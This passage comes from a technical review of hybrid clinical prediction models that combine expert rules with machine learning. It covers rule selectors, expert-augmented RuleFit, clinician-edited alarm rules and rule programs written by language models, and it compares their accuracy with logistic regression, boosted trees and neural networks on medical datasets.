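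Stability measures how often a patient gets the same classification as the three most similar patients. The selected rules tied with GRACE for the lowest stability, but high stability is not always good, since a model that classified everyone as a survivor would be perfectly stable.

The last column shows how closely each model's ranking of its inputs by importance agrees with GRACE's, based on Shapley values, a post-hoc explanation method. The selected rules score 0.83 and naive Bayes scores 0.26, but the two figures cover different inputs because Sousa had dropped ST elevation and troponin, a marker of heart damage, from the rules. GRACE ranked ST elevation second and naive Bayes ranked it last, which greatly lowered naive Bayes's score. On the six inputs that the rules kept, naive Bayes's agreement rises to 0.60.

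The reason for dropping troponin was itself doubtful. For some rules, Sousa replaced the midpoint method with clustering, which groups similar values without using data on who died. Clustering linked normal troponin with death, although patients with raised troponin died about twice as often (15% compared with 7%). It also set the creatinine threshold at 392 µmol/L, so the rule predicts survival for a patient at 234, the average among patients who died. The midpoint method would have put the threshold near 178.

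### Earlier tests against neural networks and random forests

The 2024 study included neither a neural network nor a random forest, but the group's earlier papers did. Valente and colleagues studied 1,111 patients from two Portuguese hospitals, 55 of whom died within 30 days. They averaged results over 1,000 random splits into training and test patients.

| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 |
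| Selected rules | 0.81 |
| GRACE | 0.79 |
| Neural network | 0.78 |

The neural network's training data included only 44 deaths in each split, so the rules' better performance is weak evidence that they would beat a network trained on more data. A later article from the group, *Interpretability, personalization and reliability of a machine learning based clinical decision support*, reports that the method and a neural network performed similarly on the same patients.

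*Improving the compromise between accuracy, interpretability and personalization of rule-based machine learning* (Valente, Henriques and colleagues, 2021) compared the method with random forests on three public datasets. The rules came from a random forest instead of from experts. With ten rules, the method's AUROC was 0.89 for heart disease, compared with 0.90 for a full forest, and both reached 0.99 for breast cancer. For diabetes in the Pima data, ten rules reached 0.79 and the forest 0.83. Twenty rules closed only a quarter of that gap.

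The forests contained about 1,000 rules each, so ten rules are far fewer to read. But the count of ten leaves out the selector, which needs a trained model for every rule.

### Does the selector do the predicting?

A rule is correct when its verdict matches the outcome. If the verdict is "death", the patient's chance of dying is therefore the chance that the rule is correct. If the verdict is "survival", the patient's chance of dying is 1 minus the chance that the rule is correct.

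For the 74-year-old, the selector's five numbers therefore translate into five estimates of the chance of death: 0.62, 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.70, which average 0.60. Each accepted rule predicts the outcome to which its selector already assigns the higher probability, so the rules may only put into words a prediction that the selector has already made.

The content of the rules may matter little, because reversing them can leave a prediction unchanged. Suppose a blood pressure of 142 and the absence of a stroke now predict death, while old age and a fast heart rate predict survival. Every correctness label flips, and a logistic regression trained on the new labels gives 1 minus its old output. The program then accepts only the blood pressure and stroke rules, at 0.55 and 0.70. Both predict death, so medically absurd rules produce the same prediction as before. In knowledge-based artificial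 neural networks, by contrast, reversing 30% of the conditions made accuracy worse than using no rules.

This objection applies fully to the vote that Sousa and colleagues describe. The thesis uses a different formula, taken from the 2021 study. Each rule adds its chance of being correct if it predicts death and subtracts it if it predicts survival. The program averages the results and rescales them to run from 0 to 1. Replacing each chance of being correct with the chance of death that it implies gives

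score = ½ × (average implied chance of death + share of all rules that predict death).

Half of the score is thus a plain count of the rules, with no selection at all.

The choice of formula changes the prediction for the 87-year-old. Three of the six rules predicted death, and their chances of being correct were 0.08, 0.27 and 0.30. The other three predicted survival, with chances of 0.69, 0.87 and 0.77. The average implied chance of death is 0.22, so the score is ½ × (0.22 + 0.50) = 0.36. This is above Sousa's cut-off of 0.28, so the program predicts death. Assuming the vote in the 2024 article accepts rules with a chance above 0.5, the program would accept only the three survival rules and predict survival.

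With the cut-off of 0.28, the program predicts death whenever at least four of the six rules do, whatever the selector estimates. If three rules predict death, the selector's average estimate only has to reach 0.06 for the program to do the same. In this version, the number of rules predicting death often decides the result, so it would be misleading to tell a doctor that the program picked the most suitable rules.

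The same problem affects the method's reliability score, which is meant to show how far a doctor can trust each prediction. The score is the gap between the death rules' average chance of being correct and the survival rules' average. For the 87-year-old, it is 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. But the gap is wide because the selector's estimates favor survival, while the program predicts death.

Valente and colleagues found fewer errors at higher reliability, and suggest that doctors could trust the output "almost blindly" when reliability is above 70%. They print a reliability of 72% for their example patient, but the formula gives 48%. They may have printed the patient's uncalibrated death score, 0.72, by mistake.

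### What would answer the objection

Valente, Paredes and Henriques (2021), in *Personalized and Reliable Decision Sets*, recommend using logistic regression to choose the rules for each patient if the whole system has to be interpretable. Their published results for the 1,111 heart patients came from six small neural networks, one per rule, with about 580 learned parameters in total. Logistic regression chose rules about as well, so the neural networks were unnecessary.

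The rules may not be useful even if the selector is readable. Six logistic regressions with six inputs each have 42 parameters in total, while a single regression that predicts death directly from six inputs has seven.

Simple selectors can also give implausible estimates of whether a rule is right. The age rule predicts survival for younger patients and death for older ones. Most patients in both groups survive, so the rule is usually right for the younger group and usually wrong for the older one. With a standard logistic regression, the estimate can only rise or fall steadily with age, so it is probably lowest for the oldest patients. This would explain the 0.08 for the 87-year-old, which implies an 8% chance of death, whereas Sousa's figures imply that about 30% of patients aged 80 or over in the same data died.

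It would be better to compare, on the same patients, the plain count of rules alone, the selector's average predicted chance of death alone, and the two combined. Valente and colleagues did part of this with sets of ten rules, again taken from decision trees.

| AUROC | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Breast masses on mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Fixed weights | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
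| Weights that change by patient | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The selector clearly added information, but it would also have done so if it were making most of the predictions itself. The table doesn't include the selector without the rules, which would help test this. The fixed weights were also a weak baseline, because each was just the rule's overall accuracy. Training the weights together could have reduced those of rules that repeat each other's evidence.

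Among the 1,111 heart patients, logistic regression on the same six measurements had a slightly higher AUROC than the selected rules. This is the closest available substitute for the missing row, and on this evidence the rules did not improve the ranking of patients.

### Fixed weights and weights that change by patient

Weights that change by patient can capture combinations that fixed weights miss. For example, a fast heart rate might matter more after a stroke, and a selector can raise the weight of the heart rate rule for stroke patients only. The doctor also gets a short list of the rules that the program selected as relevant to the patient.

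A model with a selector is harder to inspect, because the weight of each rule depends on all the patient's measurements and a reviewer has to study the selector as well as the rules. The GRACE points fit on one page, and a doctor can check before seeing any patient that a higher Killip class always adds points. GRACE gives an 87-year-old 18 more points for age than a 75-year-old. In a system like Sousa's, the age rule may count for less at 87 than at 75, though the rule itself would look the same for both patients.

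## Rules found in data and graded by clinicians, or drafted by language models

Each Coimbra rule for heart patients tested one measurement taken from an established risk score. Experts can't write rules this way when a useful rule might combine three of several hundred measurements, each with its own threshold. Two newer methods have a computer draft the rules. In expert-augmented machine learning, decision trees generate rules and clinicians grade them. In Medical Heuristic Learning, a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and code) writes the rules as a short program and revises it after mistakes.

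### Finding rules with trees

Expert-augmented machine learning starts with RuleFit, a method that Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced in 2008. RuleFit treats each path through a decision tree as a rule. In the earlier example of a random forest, one path gives the rule "age above 45 and glucose above 130", which equals 1 for patients who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else.

A weighted sum of the rules then gives the prediction:

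chance of the outcome = σ(b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …),

where each r is the value of a rule, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Wu, Huang and Chang (2021), in *Understanding the complexity of sepsis mortality prediction via rule discovery and analysis*, give the example of a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 80, 40 breaths per minute and a score of 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deep coma) to 15 (fully alert). A rule that requires a pressure of at most 100, at least 22 breaths and a coma score below 15 has the value 1 for this patient. Suppose its weight is 1.2, a second rule with a weight of 0.8 also holds, no other rule does, and b is −1.5. The predicted chance of death is σ(−1.5 + 1.2 + 0.8) = 0.62.

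Trees produce more rules than anyone could read, and many are near duplicates. RuleFit removes most of them with LASSO, which adds a penalty of λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the error. In the simplest case, with one positive weight and an error of (w − w₀)², the penalty lowers the best weight from w₀ to w₀ − λ/2, or to 0 if w₀ is smaller than λ/2. With λ at 0.4, a weight of 1.2 falls to 1.0, and a weight of 0.15 falls to 0, which removes its rule from the model.

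RuleFit produced 77 rules from the records of 2,021 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wu and colleagues used statistical tests to choose 62 of them, which predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.78. Their summary of the patients lists those who died as younger and more alert, on average, than the survivors, with about half as much bilirubin in their blood. Two columns were probably swapped, and someone with medical knowledge should check the data behind such rules for errors like this.

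### Asking clinicians about patients

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues added clinicians' judgment to rules learned from data in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019, published in a journal in 2020). They used a large set of intensive care records to derive 126 rules for predicting death in hospital. Fifteen clinicians then rated the risk of the patients each rule described, compared with all patients. Rating this risk is easier than judging a rule's weight, which depends on every other rule in the model.

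The clinicians agreed with the data on most rules. Gennatas and colleagues examined the rules with the most disagreement and found a miscoded variable and a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that makes the link between a measurement and an outcome misleading. Removing the disputed rules improved predictions for patients outside the training sample, and the model needed less training data.

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. Extubation means taking out the breathing tube. Doctors may have to put the tube back if they remove it too early, but the child has a higher risk of pneumonia and lung injury if they wait too long.

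The data covered 1,436 intubations of 1,092 children in two intensive care units. For every four-hour period, the model predicted whether the child would have come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Decision trees generated 96 rules, and LASSO kept 46. Digitale and colleagues then surveyed 25 clinicians: 12 senior doctors, seven doctors in specialist training, four nurses and two respiratory therapists. For each rule, the survey compared the children who matched it with all the children, showing the typical values and range of each measurement for both groups. The clinicians rated the matching children's chance of successful extubation from 1 (much higher) to 5 (much lower). Half of the clinicians finished within 20 minutes.

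### Measuring disagreement

Digitale and colleagues ranked the 46 rules twice, from the lowest chance of successful extubation to the highest. The first ranking used the share of successes in the training data, and the second used the clinicians' average answers. The disagreement on a rule is

(rank in the data − rank by clinicians) ÷ standard deviation of the clinicians' answers.

One rule describes children who needed fairly low airway pressure from the ventilator but were in a deep coma, with a typical coma score of 4. It ranks 30th in the data and fourth among the clinicians, whose answers had a standard deviation of 0.69. The disagreement is (30 − 4)/0.69 = 37.7. The positive sign means these children did better in the data than the clinicians expected.

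| Children the rule describes | Rank in data | Rank by clinicians | Standard deviation | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the ventilator for 12 hours, lightly sedated | 1 | 43 | 0.65 | −65.1 |
| Low airway pressure, deep coma | 30 | 4 | 0.69 | 37.7 |
| Tube not placed on the day of surgery, ventilator set to a low breathing rate | 17 | 32 | 0.41 | −36.7 |
| High oxygen setting | 22 | 13 | 0.29 | 31.2 |
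| On the ventilator for about 25 days | 26 | 8 | 0.82 | 22.0 |
| High pressure at the end of each breath | 4 | 10 | 0.33 | −18.1 |
| On the ventilator for about 17 days | 32 | 17 | 0.83 | 18.0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to opinions that the clinicians share. The ranks differ by 6 places for one of the last two rules and 15 for the other, but the two rules have almost the same disagreement because the clinicians agreed with each other much more on the first.

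But clinicians can also agree that a rule is uninformative. For the rule about tubes not placed on the day of surgery, they mostly answered "no difference". Their average answer ranked the rule 32nd, because they had rated most other groups as worse than average. Since their answers varied little, the formula made a gap of 15 places the third-largest disagreement. If every clinician gave the same answer, the standard deviation would be zero and the formula would be undefined.

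The last step refits the weights with a penalty of λ × |disagreement| × w² for each rule. In the simple case used for LASSO, the best weight is w₀/(1 + λ × |disagreement|). With λ at 0.02, the rule about children in a coma keeps 57% of its weight, while a rule with a disagreement of 2 keeps 96%. This penalty shrinks weights but doesn't make them exactly zero. Digitale and colleagues also tried a harsher version that deletes the most disputed rules and refits the rest.

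### A small gain in a second unit

One of the two units supplied the training data and a first test set of later patients, and the other supplied the external test set.

| Model | AUROC, same unit | AUROC, other unit |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit, no clinicians | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Disputed rules penalised | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule deleted | 0.814 | 0.797 |
| 3 rules deleted | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 7 rules deleted | 0.810 | 0.797 |
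| 11 rules deleted | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Clinicians' input slightly lowered performance in the first unit and raised it in the second, as would be expected if some rules reflected peculiarities of the first unit. The largest gain was 0.007 (95% interval 0.002 to 0.013), or about seven more correctly ordered pairs of periods in every thousand. Digitale and colleagues call the differences small and unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest that the gain might have been larger if the two units, which belong to the same health system, had been less alike.

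Even this gain may not be due entirely to the clinicians. Every version that used their answers also refitted the weights with the squared penalty, while the original model kept its LASSO weights. A refit of all 46 rules with equal penalties would help separate the two effects, but that comparison is missing. Deleting a single rule also produced most of the gain, so the other 45 gradings added little. Digitale and colleagues tried seven versions but had no third group of patients for choosing among them, so the best result is probably slightly too high.

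### Who was right?

The most disputed rule covers lightly sedated children who had been on a ventilator for 12 hours. None of those in the training data had successfully come off it 12 hours later, but the clinicians rated their chances as well above average. The success rate was 0.2 in the first test set and 0.4 in the other unit, so the zero rate was peculiar to the training patients and deleting the rule made sense.

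That does not prove the clinicians judged these children correctly. Digitale and colleagues suspect that some took the 12 hours to mean that a medical team had considered the child ready to come off the ventilator. It meant only that the child was still on the ventilator at that point, and the typical child stayed on for about four days. The clinicians may also have been too pessimistic about children who had been on a ventilator for weeks, since almost all children come off eventually.

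The data look more suspect for the children in a coma. The clinicians gave similar ratings to another rule about children with low coma scores, and the data matched those ratings much more closely. Digitale and colleagues infer that something else about the first group explains its high rank.

The clinicians' ratings and the data may also have measured different things. The clinicians rated the chance that an extubation would succeed, but the data mostly recorded when staff chose to attempt one. A child who could have breathed unaided counted as a failure in the data if nobody removed the tube.

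A pattern found in data and a clinician's judgment that contradicts it can both be correct. Digitale and colleagues describe an earlier model that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. A clinician who called these patients high-risk would also have been right about their risk without that treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put patients with asthma in danger.

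An automatic penalty does not account for these distinctions, because it always treats the clinicians as right. If they share a mistaken belief, the more they agree, the more heavily the formula penalises the correct rule. A disagreement between the clinicians and the data is more useful as a reason to check the data, which is how Gennatas and colleagues found the miscoded variable. The review of the children's data found no major faults of this kind.

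### Letting clinicians edit the rules

In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) let clinicians rewrite rules as well as grade them. Their system warns intensive care staff that a patient's blood pressure or blood oxygen may fall dangerously low within three hours. It uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, recorded every second. The data came from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou, China, who had 4,608 such events.

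Wang and colleagues took 3,198 rules from a random forest and used LASSO to cut them to 389 before any expert saw them. Three experts scored each remaining rule from 1 (poor fit with medical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). Wang and colleagues say they removed a rule only if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third. They therefore kept rules that the experts rejected but the data supported, whereas Digitale and colleagues would have penalised those rules.

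This criterion can't explain all the deletions. A third of the 389 rules is about 130, but 209 were deleted, leaving 180. Wang and colleagues also excluded rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell, which may account for the rest.

Fifteen experts next reviewed the alarms that each of the 180 rules had set off in the training patients. They voted on which conditions to change or add, and a program then searched for the best thresholds. The finished system has no rule weights, because it sets off an alarm whenever all the conditions of any one rule are met.

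Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). On test patients from the same hospital, F1 was 0.48 before LASSO, 0.52 with 389 rules and 0.56 after the experts' work. The last gain also includes any effect of the new search for thresholds, so it is unclear how much the experts contributed.

The external test used 4,177 patients from a Boston hospital, who had 2,529 events. The precision figures in the table below are estimates calculated from F1 and the share of events found.

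| System | Events found | Precision | F1 | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-edited rules | 1,045 | about 74% | 0.53 | 20 minutes |
| Random forest, standard cut-off | 851 | about 73% | 0.46 | 30 minutes |
| Random forest, cut-off tuned for F1 | 1,109 | about 53% | 0.48 | 40 minutes |

At about the same precision, the edited rules found 194 more events than the random forest but gave ten minutes less warning. The tuned forest found slightly more events than the rules and gave twice as much warning, but raised more false alarms. Which is better depends on what staff can do in 20 minutes. Boosted trees, which are built one after another to correct the remaining errors, had a higher AUROC than the random forest (0.85 compared with 0.83), so the forest was not the strongest model to compare with the rules.

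Clinicians also helped define the events. For at least 27% of the Boston events, the records showed no treatment, but experts judged that treatment would have been appropriate. The edited rules may therefore match the events partly because clinicians with similar opinions shaped both.

The rules are long, averaging 8.9 conditions, so the bedside display sorts all 180 into nine simple patterns, such as rising heart rate with falling blood pressure, and shows the full rule in a separate panel. Wang and colleagues give no examples of rules on which the experts and the data disagreed.

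Editing also changes the balance of errors in a predictable way. In *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients*, experts reviewed machine-learned rules for outpatients with cancer. Researchers could test only one of the experts' suggestions on the existing data. It added a condition to one rule, which raised the rule's precision and lowered its recall. An extra condition joined by "and" can never make a rule find more cases, so if clinicians keep adding conditions without adding new rules, the rules will miss more patients.

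### Programs written by a language model

Clinicians still have to read every rule in these methods. In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts and revises the rules and supplies the medical knowledge. Its idea of learning without gradients comes from a May 2026 blog post by Jiayi Weng.

The language model can write two kinds of program. A branching program sends each patient down one path of tests. For diabetes, it might first check whether glucose is at least 140. If so, it reports diabetes when BMI is at least 30 or, failing that, when age is at least 50. An additive program adds up points, perhaps 2 for the glucose condition and 1 each for BMI and age, and reports diabetes if the total is at least 3. Both programs would report diabetes for the 52-year-old woman from the earlier example, who has a glucose of 165 and a BMI of 29.

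These two programs agree on every patient, but editing them has different effects. A new test at the end of a branch affects only the patients who reach it. Adding a point for family history to the additive program would let a patient with normal glucose reach 3 points from BMI, age and family history alone.

The method works as follows:

1. Ordinary statistical software summarises each measurement in the training patients and its link with the outcome.
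2. The language model receives only a description of the task and the names of the measurements. For each one, it writes down the expected link with the outcome, a medical reason, a suggested threshold and its confidence.
3. The language model combines both sources in a first program, with a comment that explains each branch.
4. The software runs the program on the training patients. The language model then receives a sample of the errors, a sample of the cases that the last revision broke, and all earlier versions. It may change one or two thresholds or weights, or add or remove up to two rules.
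5. After the last round, the software keeps the version that performed best on a separate validation set.

The finished program classifies new patients without the language model. In one run, the first version correctly identified about 95% of positive cases but only about 15% of negative ones. The software selected the tenth version, which was better balanced.

### Small samples

Xu and colleagues tested the method on depression in UK Biobank, a large British health study, using substances measured in blood. They also used CCID, a private critical care database, and MIMIC, a public one. They compared the rule programs with ten other models, including boosted trees and three kinds of neural network, but not a random forest.

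The table shows average accuracy over three runs. Half of the test patients were positive, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Training patients | Biobank: rule program | Biobank: boosted trees | Biobank: neural network | CCID: rule program | CCID: boosted trees | CCID: neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.3% | 52.9% | 54.7% | 64.1% | 51.9% | 56.5% |
| 100 | 54.8% | 57.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
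| 1,000 | 58.3% | 63.3% | 59.4% | 70.8% | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| 3,000 | 56.1% | 67.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 75.2% | 72.0% |

On CCID with ten training patients, the rule program clearly outperformed the other models, the best of which reached only 58.2%. With 1,000 patients or more, it fell behind on both datasets. On Biobank with 3,000 patients, the best boosted trees were 68.8% accurate, almost 13 points ahead of the rule program.

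Xu and colleagues mainly compare F1 scores, which make the rule programs look better. A program that labels everyone positive on these test sets has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.667. On Biobank with ten training patients, the rule program's F1 of 0.623 was the highest among the models that did not label everyone positive. But it correctly classified only 28.5% of the patients without depression, and its accuracy was close to that of guessing.

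The figure of ten training patients is also misleading, because the software chose the final version using 1,000 more patients with known outcomes. A clinic with only ten such patients could not choose a version this way, and one with 1,010 would do better to train on most of them.

The MIMIC test covered a change in how doctors assess sepsis, from a checklist of signs of inflammation (SIRS) to a score for failing organs (SOFA). Each model was trained on 1,000 patients with the old measurement, then adapted to the new one with 40 more. The revised rule program had the highest F1 (0.685), but its accuracy was 58.9%, compared with 63.2% to 65.5% for the other models. A rule program written from scratch for the 40 patients was about as accurate (59.1%). The revision is easy to inspect because each change is a visible edit to the program, but it did not make the predictions more accurate.

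### Unbalanced samples

Xu and colleagues also trained the models on samples with 50 negative patients for every positive one, then tested them on balanced groups.

| Training data | Rule program: sensitivity | Rule program: specificity | Boosted trees: sensitivity | Boosted trees: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCID, 1,000 patients | 76.0% | 58.9% | 1.5% | 100% |
| CCID, 3,000 patients | 60.9% | 81.1% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
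| Biobank, 1,000 patients | 37.7% | 74.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Biobank, 3,000 patients | 97.9% | 2.9% | 0% | 100% |

The cut-off alone could explain why the boosted trees seem to have learned nothing. Only 2% of the training patients were positive, so a patient with ten times the average risk would get a score of about 20%, well below the 50% cut-off that Xu and colleagues kept. The trees may have ranked the patients well and still classified almost everyone as negative. A lower cut-off would correct this, and AUROC would measure the ranking, but the comparison includes neither.

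The rule programs had two safeguards against this problem. The language model had instructions not to classify almost everyone the same way, and the software chose the final version on a balanced validation set. Even so, the program in the last row classified nearly everyone as positive, which was unexpected because its training data had almost no positive patients.

### Does a language model count as an expert?

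Xu and colleagues do not report that clinicians reviewed the finished rules, so their programs do not yet qualify as hybrid classifiers. One could object that the language model learned medicine from textbooks and articles that experts wrote. The model also gives a reason for every threshold, which many human experts never did.

The experiments show that this knowledge can help when there are few training patients. On CCID with ten training patients, accuracy was 57.1% when the language model received only the statistical summaries and 64.1% when it also used its own table of medical knowledge. With 1,000 patients, accuracy was 70.7% without the table and 70.8% with it, so the thresholds probably depended more on the data than on medical knowledge at that size.

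The reasons a language model states for its rules are weaker evidence of expertise. When the model moves a threshold because the old one caused errors, it must still write a medical or design reason for the new one. The software checks that the program runs, but not whether the reason is true. A clinician who reads the reason may mistake a threshold adjusted to fit a few training patients for established medicine.

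The rules also depend on which language model writes them. For depression, rules from GPT-5.5 correctly identified 19% of the patients without the condition, while rules from Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 50%. Results varied even with the same model. Using 1,000 training patients, rules from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max correctly identified 53% of the patients without depression in one experiment and 26% in another. Human experts also disagree, but a hospital can ask them to explain their differences and take responsibility for a decision.

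Clinical review would take little time. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, clinicians graded 46 rules in about 20 minutes, and clinicians could grade the patients described by each branch of a language model's program in the same way. They should not see the program's comments while grading, because a fluent medical reason could persuade them to accept a rule they would otherwise question.

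## Accuracy against neural networks and random forests

Hospitals that choose readable rules may get less accurate predictions. When DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a programme on explainable artificial intelligence, it presented a chart in which models lost accuracy smoothly as they became easier to explain. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls that chart "fictional". She argues that such a trade-off is unusual when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood glucose, and that many researchers don't try to build a readable model because they believe in it. She concedes that some high-stakes tasks might still need an opaque model.

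In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and several colleagues state the claim more carefully, applying it to the whole process of working with data rather than to a single round of training. People who can read a model can find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again, much as clinicians' gradings of rules exposed a miscoded variable in intensive care records. Rudin and colleagues also accept that accuracy almost always suffers when a model has to be very small. A hybrid classifier may therefore predict poorly if its rule base is kept short enough to read.

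In Rudin's argument, the readable model is chosen using the data. A hybrid classifier's rules come from experts or need their approval, so it could lose accuracy even where Rudin is right.

### Logistic regression against less readable models

Researchers can test Rudin's claim directly with logistic regression. It multiplies each measurement by a learned weight, adds the results and passes the total through a sigmoid, so a reader can see what each measurement contributes. Deist and colleagues compared it with five other models on 12 radiotherapy datasets of 131 to 922 patients. A random forest had the highest AUROC on six datasets and logistic regression on four. The other four models, including a small neural network, led on at most two.

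In *Interpretable machine learning for prediction of leptomeningeal metastasis in lung adenocarcinoma*, a 2026 study of lung cancer that spreads to the membranes around the brain, logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.789 for a random forest. A single decision tree reached only 0.645, so the two readable models differed widely in accuracy on the same data.

*Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* (Wu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on eight sets of records from one hospital in Jining, China, repeating fivefold cross-validation ten times. The table shows four of the tasks. CatBoost is a program for boosted decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network pretrained for use on tables.

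| Task | Patients | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke of unknown cause, from laboratory tests | 289 | 0.831 | 0.883 | 0.887 |
| Stroke of unknown cause, from heart ultrasound | 310 | 0.785 | 0.786 | 0.784 |
| Adenomyosis, a disease of the womb | 1,192 | 0.887 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Blood clots in intensive care | 789 | 0.693 | 0.775 | 0.777 |

Logistic regression matched CatBoost on two tasks and fell 0.05 and 0.08 behind on the others. The two stroke tasks had similar numbers of patients, so their results probably differ because of the measurements. Logistic regression assumes that risk either rises steadily or falls steadily as each measurement increases. It does badly if both low and high values are dangerous, or if one finding matters only alongside another. Rules with thresholds can express both patterns, so other readable models won't necessarily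 fall behind where logistic regression does.

Rudin is therefore right that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but the trade-off does exist on some tabular medical datasets. The only way to find out whether it exists on a particular dataset is to run both kinds of model on it.

### The strongest current competitors

Boosted trees are usually more accurate than random forests and ordinary neural networks on tabular medical data, and pretrained tabular models now compete with boosted trees. One of these pretrained models, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table of patients with known outcomes, it predicts the outcome for another patient without further training.

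*TabPFN-3* (2026), by the developers of TabPFN, states that pretrained models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. An independent study, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026), compared an earlier version, TabPFN 2.5, with 12 conventional models on 12 medical tasks, using data from 788 to 139,528 patients. TabPFN beat the best conventional model on two tasks and lost to it on ten, mostly by less than 0.02 AUROC. The comparison slightly favours the conventional models, because TabPFN was compared with whichever of the 12 scored best on each task. The best conventional model was a form of boosted trees on 11 tasks and a random forest on one.

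Pretrained models may be more complex than they need to be. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (Cannistraci and Vogt, 2026) replaced half of the layers in each of eight pretrained models with a simple linear calculation and tested them on 171 datasets. The median loss in AUROC was at most 0.002, and one of the shortened models, TabFM, beat tuned boosted trees. People still can't interpret the shortened models, because the remaining layers use features that have no medical names.

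Neural networks vary too much in accuracy to serve as a single benchmark. TabPFN was among the best models in the tests by Wu and colleagues, while TabNet, another neural network for tables, had an AUROC of 0.350 on the first stroke task, worse than guessing. They tuned the tree models but ran TabNet with default or recommended settings, so beating it is weak evidence of a hybrid's accuracy. On the Pima diabetes data, TabPFN reached an AUROC of 0.841 and CatBoost 0.834, close to the 0.846 that the best logical rules achieved on a single small test set.

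### Weighted rules for smoking treatments

The rule system in *ESC-Rules* (Glauer, West and colleagues, 2022) came close to what designers of hybrid classifiers hope for. It predicted the results of treatments to help people stop smoking. The data covered 1,198 arms of published trials (an arm is a group of participants who received the same treatment). The 77 features included the participants' average age and whether a doctor delivered the treatment.

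The program learned its rules from the data, within limits set by expert knowledge from an ontology (a formal list of concepts and the relations between them). For example, the drug bupropion comes as a pill, so training penalised any rule that required both "bupropion" and "not a pill". It also penalised long rules and conditions that another condition already implied.

As in neural logic networks, a condition with weight w that holds to degree x contributes 1 − w(1 − x). The paper says a rule's strength is the largest of these values, but its examples fit the smallest, which is also the right choice for conditions joined by "and". One example rule has the conditions "adult participants", "doctor" and "pill", with weights of 1, 0.46 and 0.39. If the participants are adults who took a pill but saw no doctor, the rule applies with a strength of 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

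On unseen data, the weighted rules made smaller errors than a random forest and slightly larger errors than a neural network. The random forest was a weak baseline because each of its 100 trees was limited to seven leaves, and so to seven different predictions. The neural network was a stronger baseline, with about 27,000 trainable parameters.

Glauer and colleagues used one test set and showed the errors in a chart without giving the values, so the size of the gap is unclear. They also do not say whether arms of the same trial could appear in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier for every model. The result suggests that expert constraints can be added with little loss of accuracy, but it concerns the average outcomes of groups, not diagnoses of individual patients.

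### Rules that did better without training

In a study of psychiatric notes, hand-written rules did better than a neural network, and combining the two gave the worst result. The study, *Automatic mining of symptom severity from psychiatric evaluation notes* (Karystianis, Nevado and colleagues, 2017), graded patients' symptoms as absent, mild, moderate or severe. An expert read 50 of the 325 training notes, and the team wrote about 210 rules that match phrases. For example, "arrested for DUI" (driving under the influence) counts as severe. If several rules match, the most severe grade applies.

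The neural network received counts of common and medically relevant words, along with matches for some simple phrases. The combined system used the same kind of network, but its inputs were the number of times each expert rule matched.

| Method | Score on 325 training notes | Score on 216 new notes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 89.9 | 80.1 |
| Neural network | 93.0 | 73.4 |
| Rules fed into the network | 89.3 | 72.1 |

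These scores measure how close each grade was to the right one, not the percentage of correct answers, so a program that grades a severe case as moderate still earns two thirds of the points. The rules gave the exact grade for 142 of the 216 new notes, or 66%. The task was hard for people too, since two psychiatrists disagreed on about 40% of the notes.

The combined system kept the experts' rules but dropped their instruction that the most severe match decides the classification. The network had to learn a replacement for that instruction from 325 notes, and its first layer alone had about 20,000 weights. The score on severe cases fell from 76.7 with the original rules to 53.5 with the combined system. Karystianis and colleagues attribute the poor results to overfitting, which cross-validation on the training notes had not revealed.

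The study is evidence against putting a large network on top of a good rule base. It is weaker evidence about classifiers that learn one weight per rule, which would have needed about 210 weights instead of 20,000.

### Accuracy and explanation ratings with four positive patients

Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, reject the trade-off between accuracy and good explanations, arguing that both come from a deep understanding of the data. In their "reflective cognitive architecture", one language model predicts each patient's outcome with the help of written rules, another revises the rules after mistakes, and a third checks them against summary statistics. No clinician wrote the rules, and they guide the final prediction but do not determine it.

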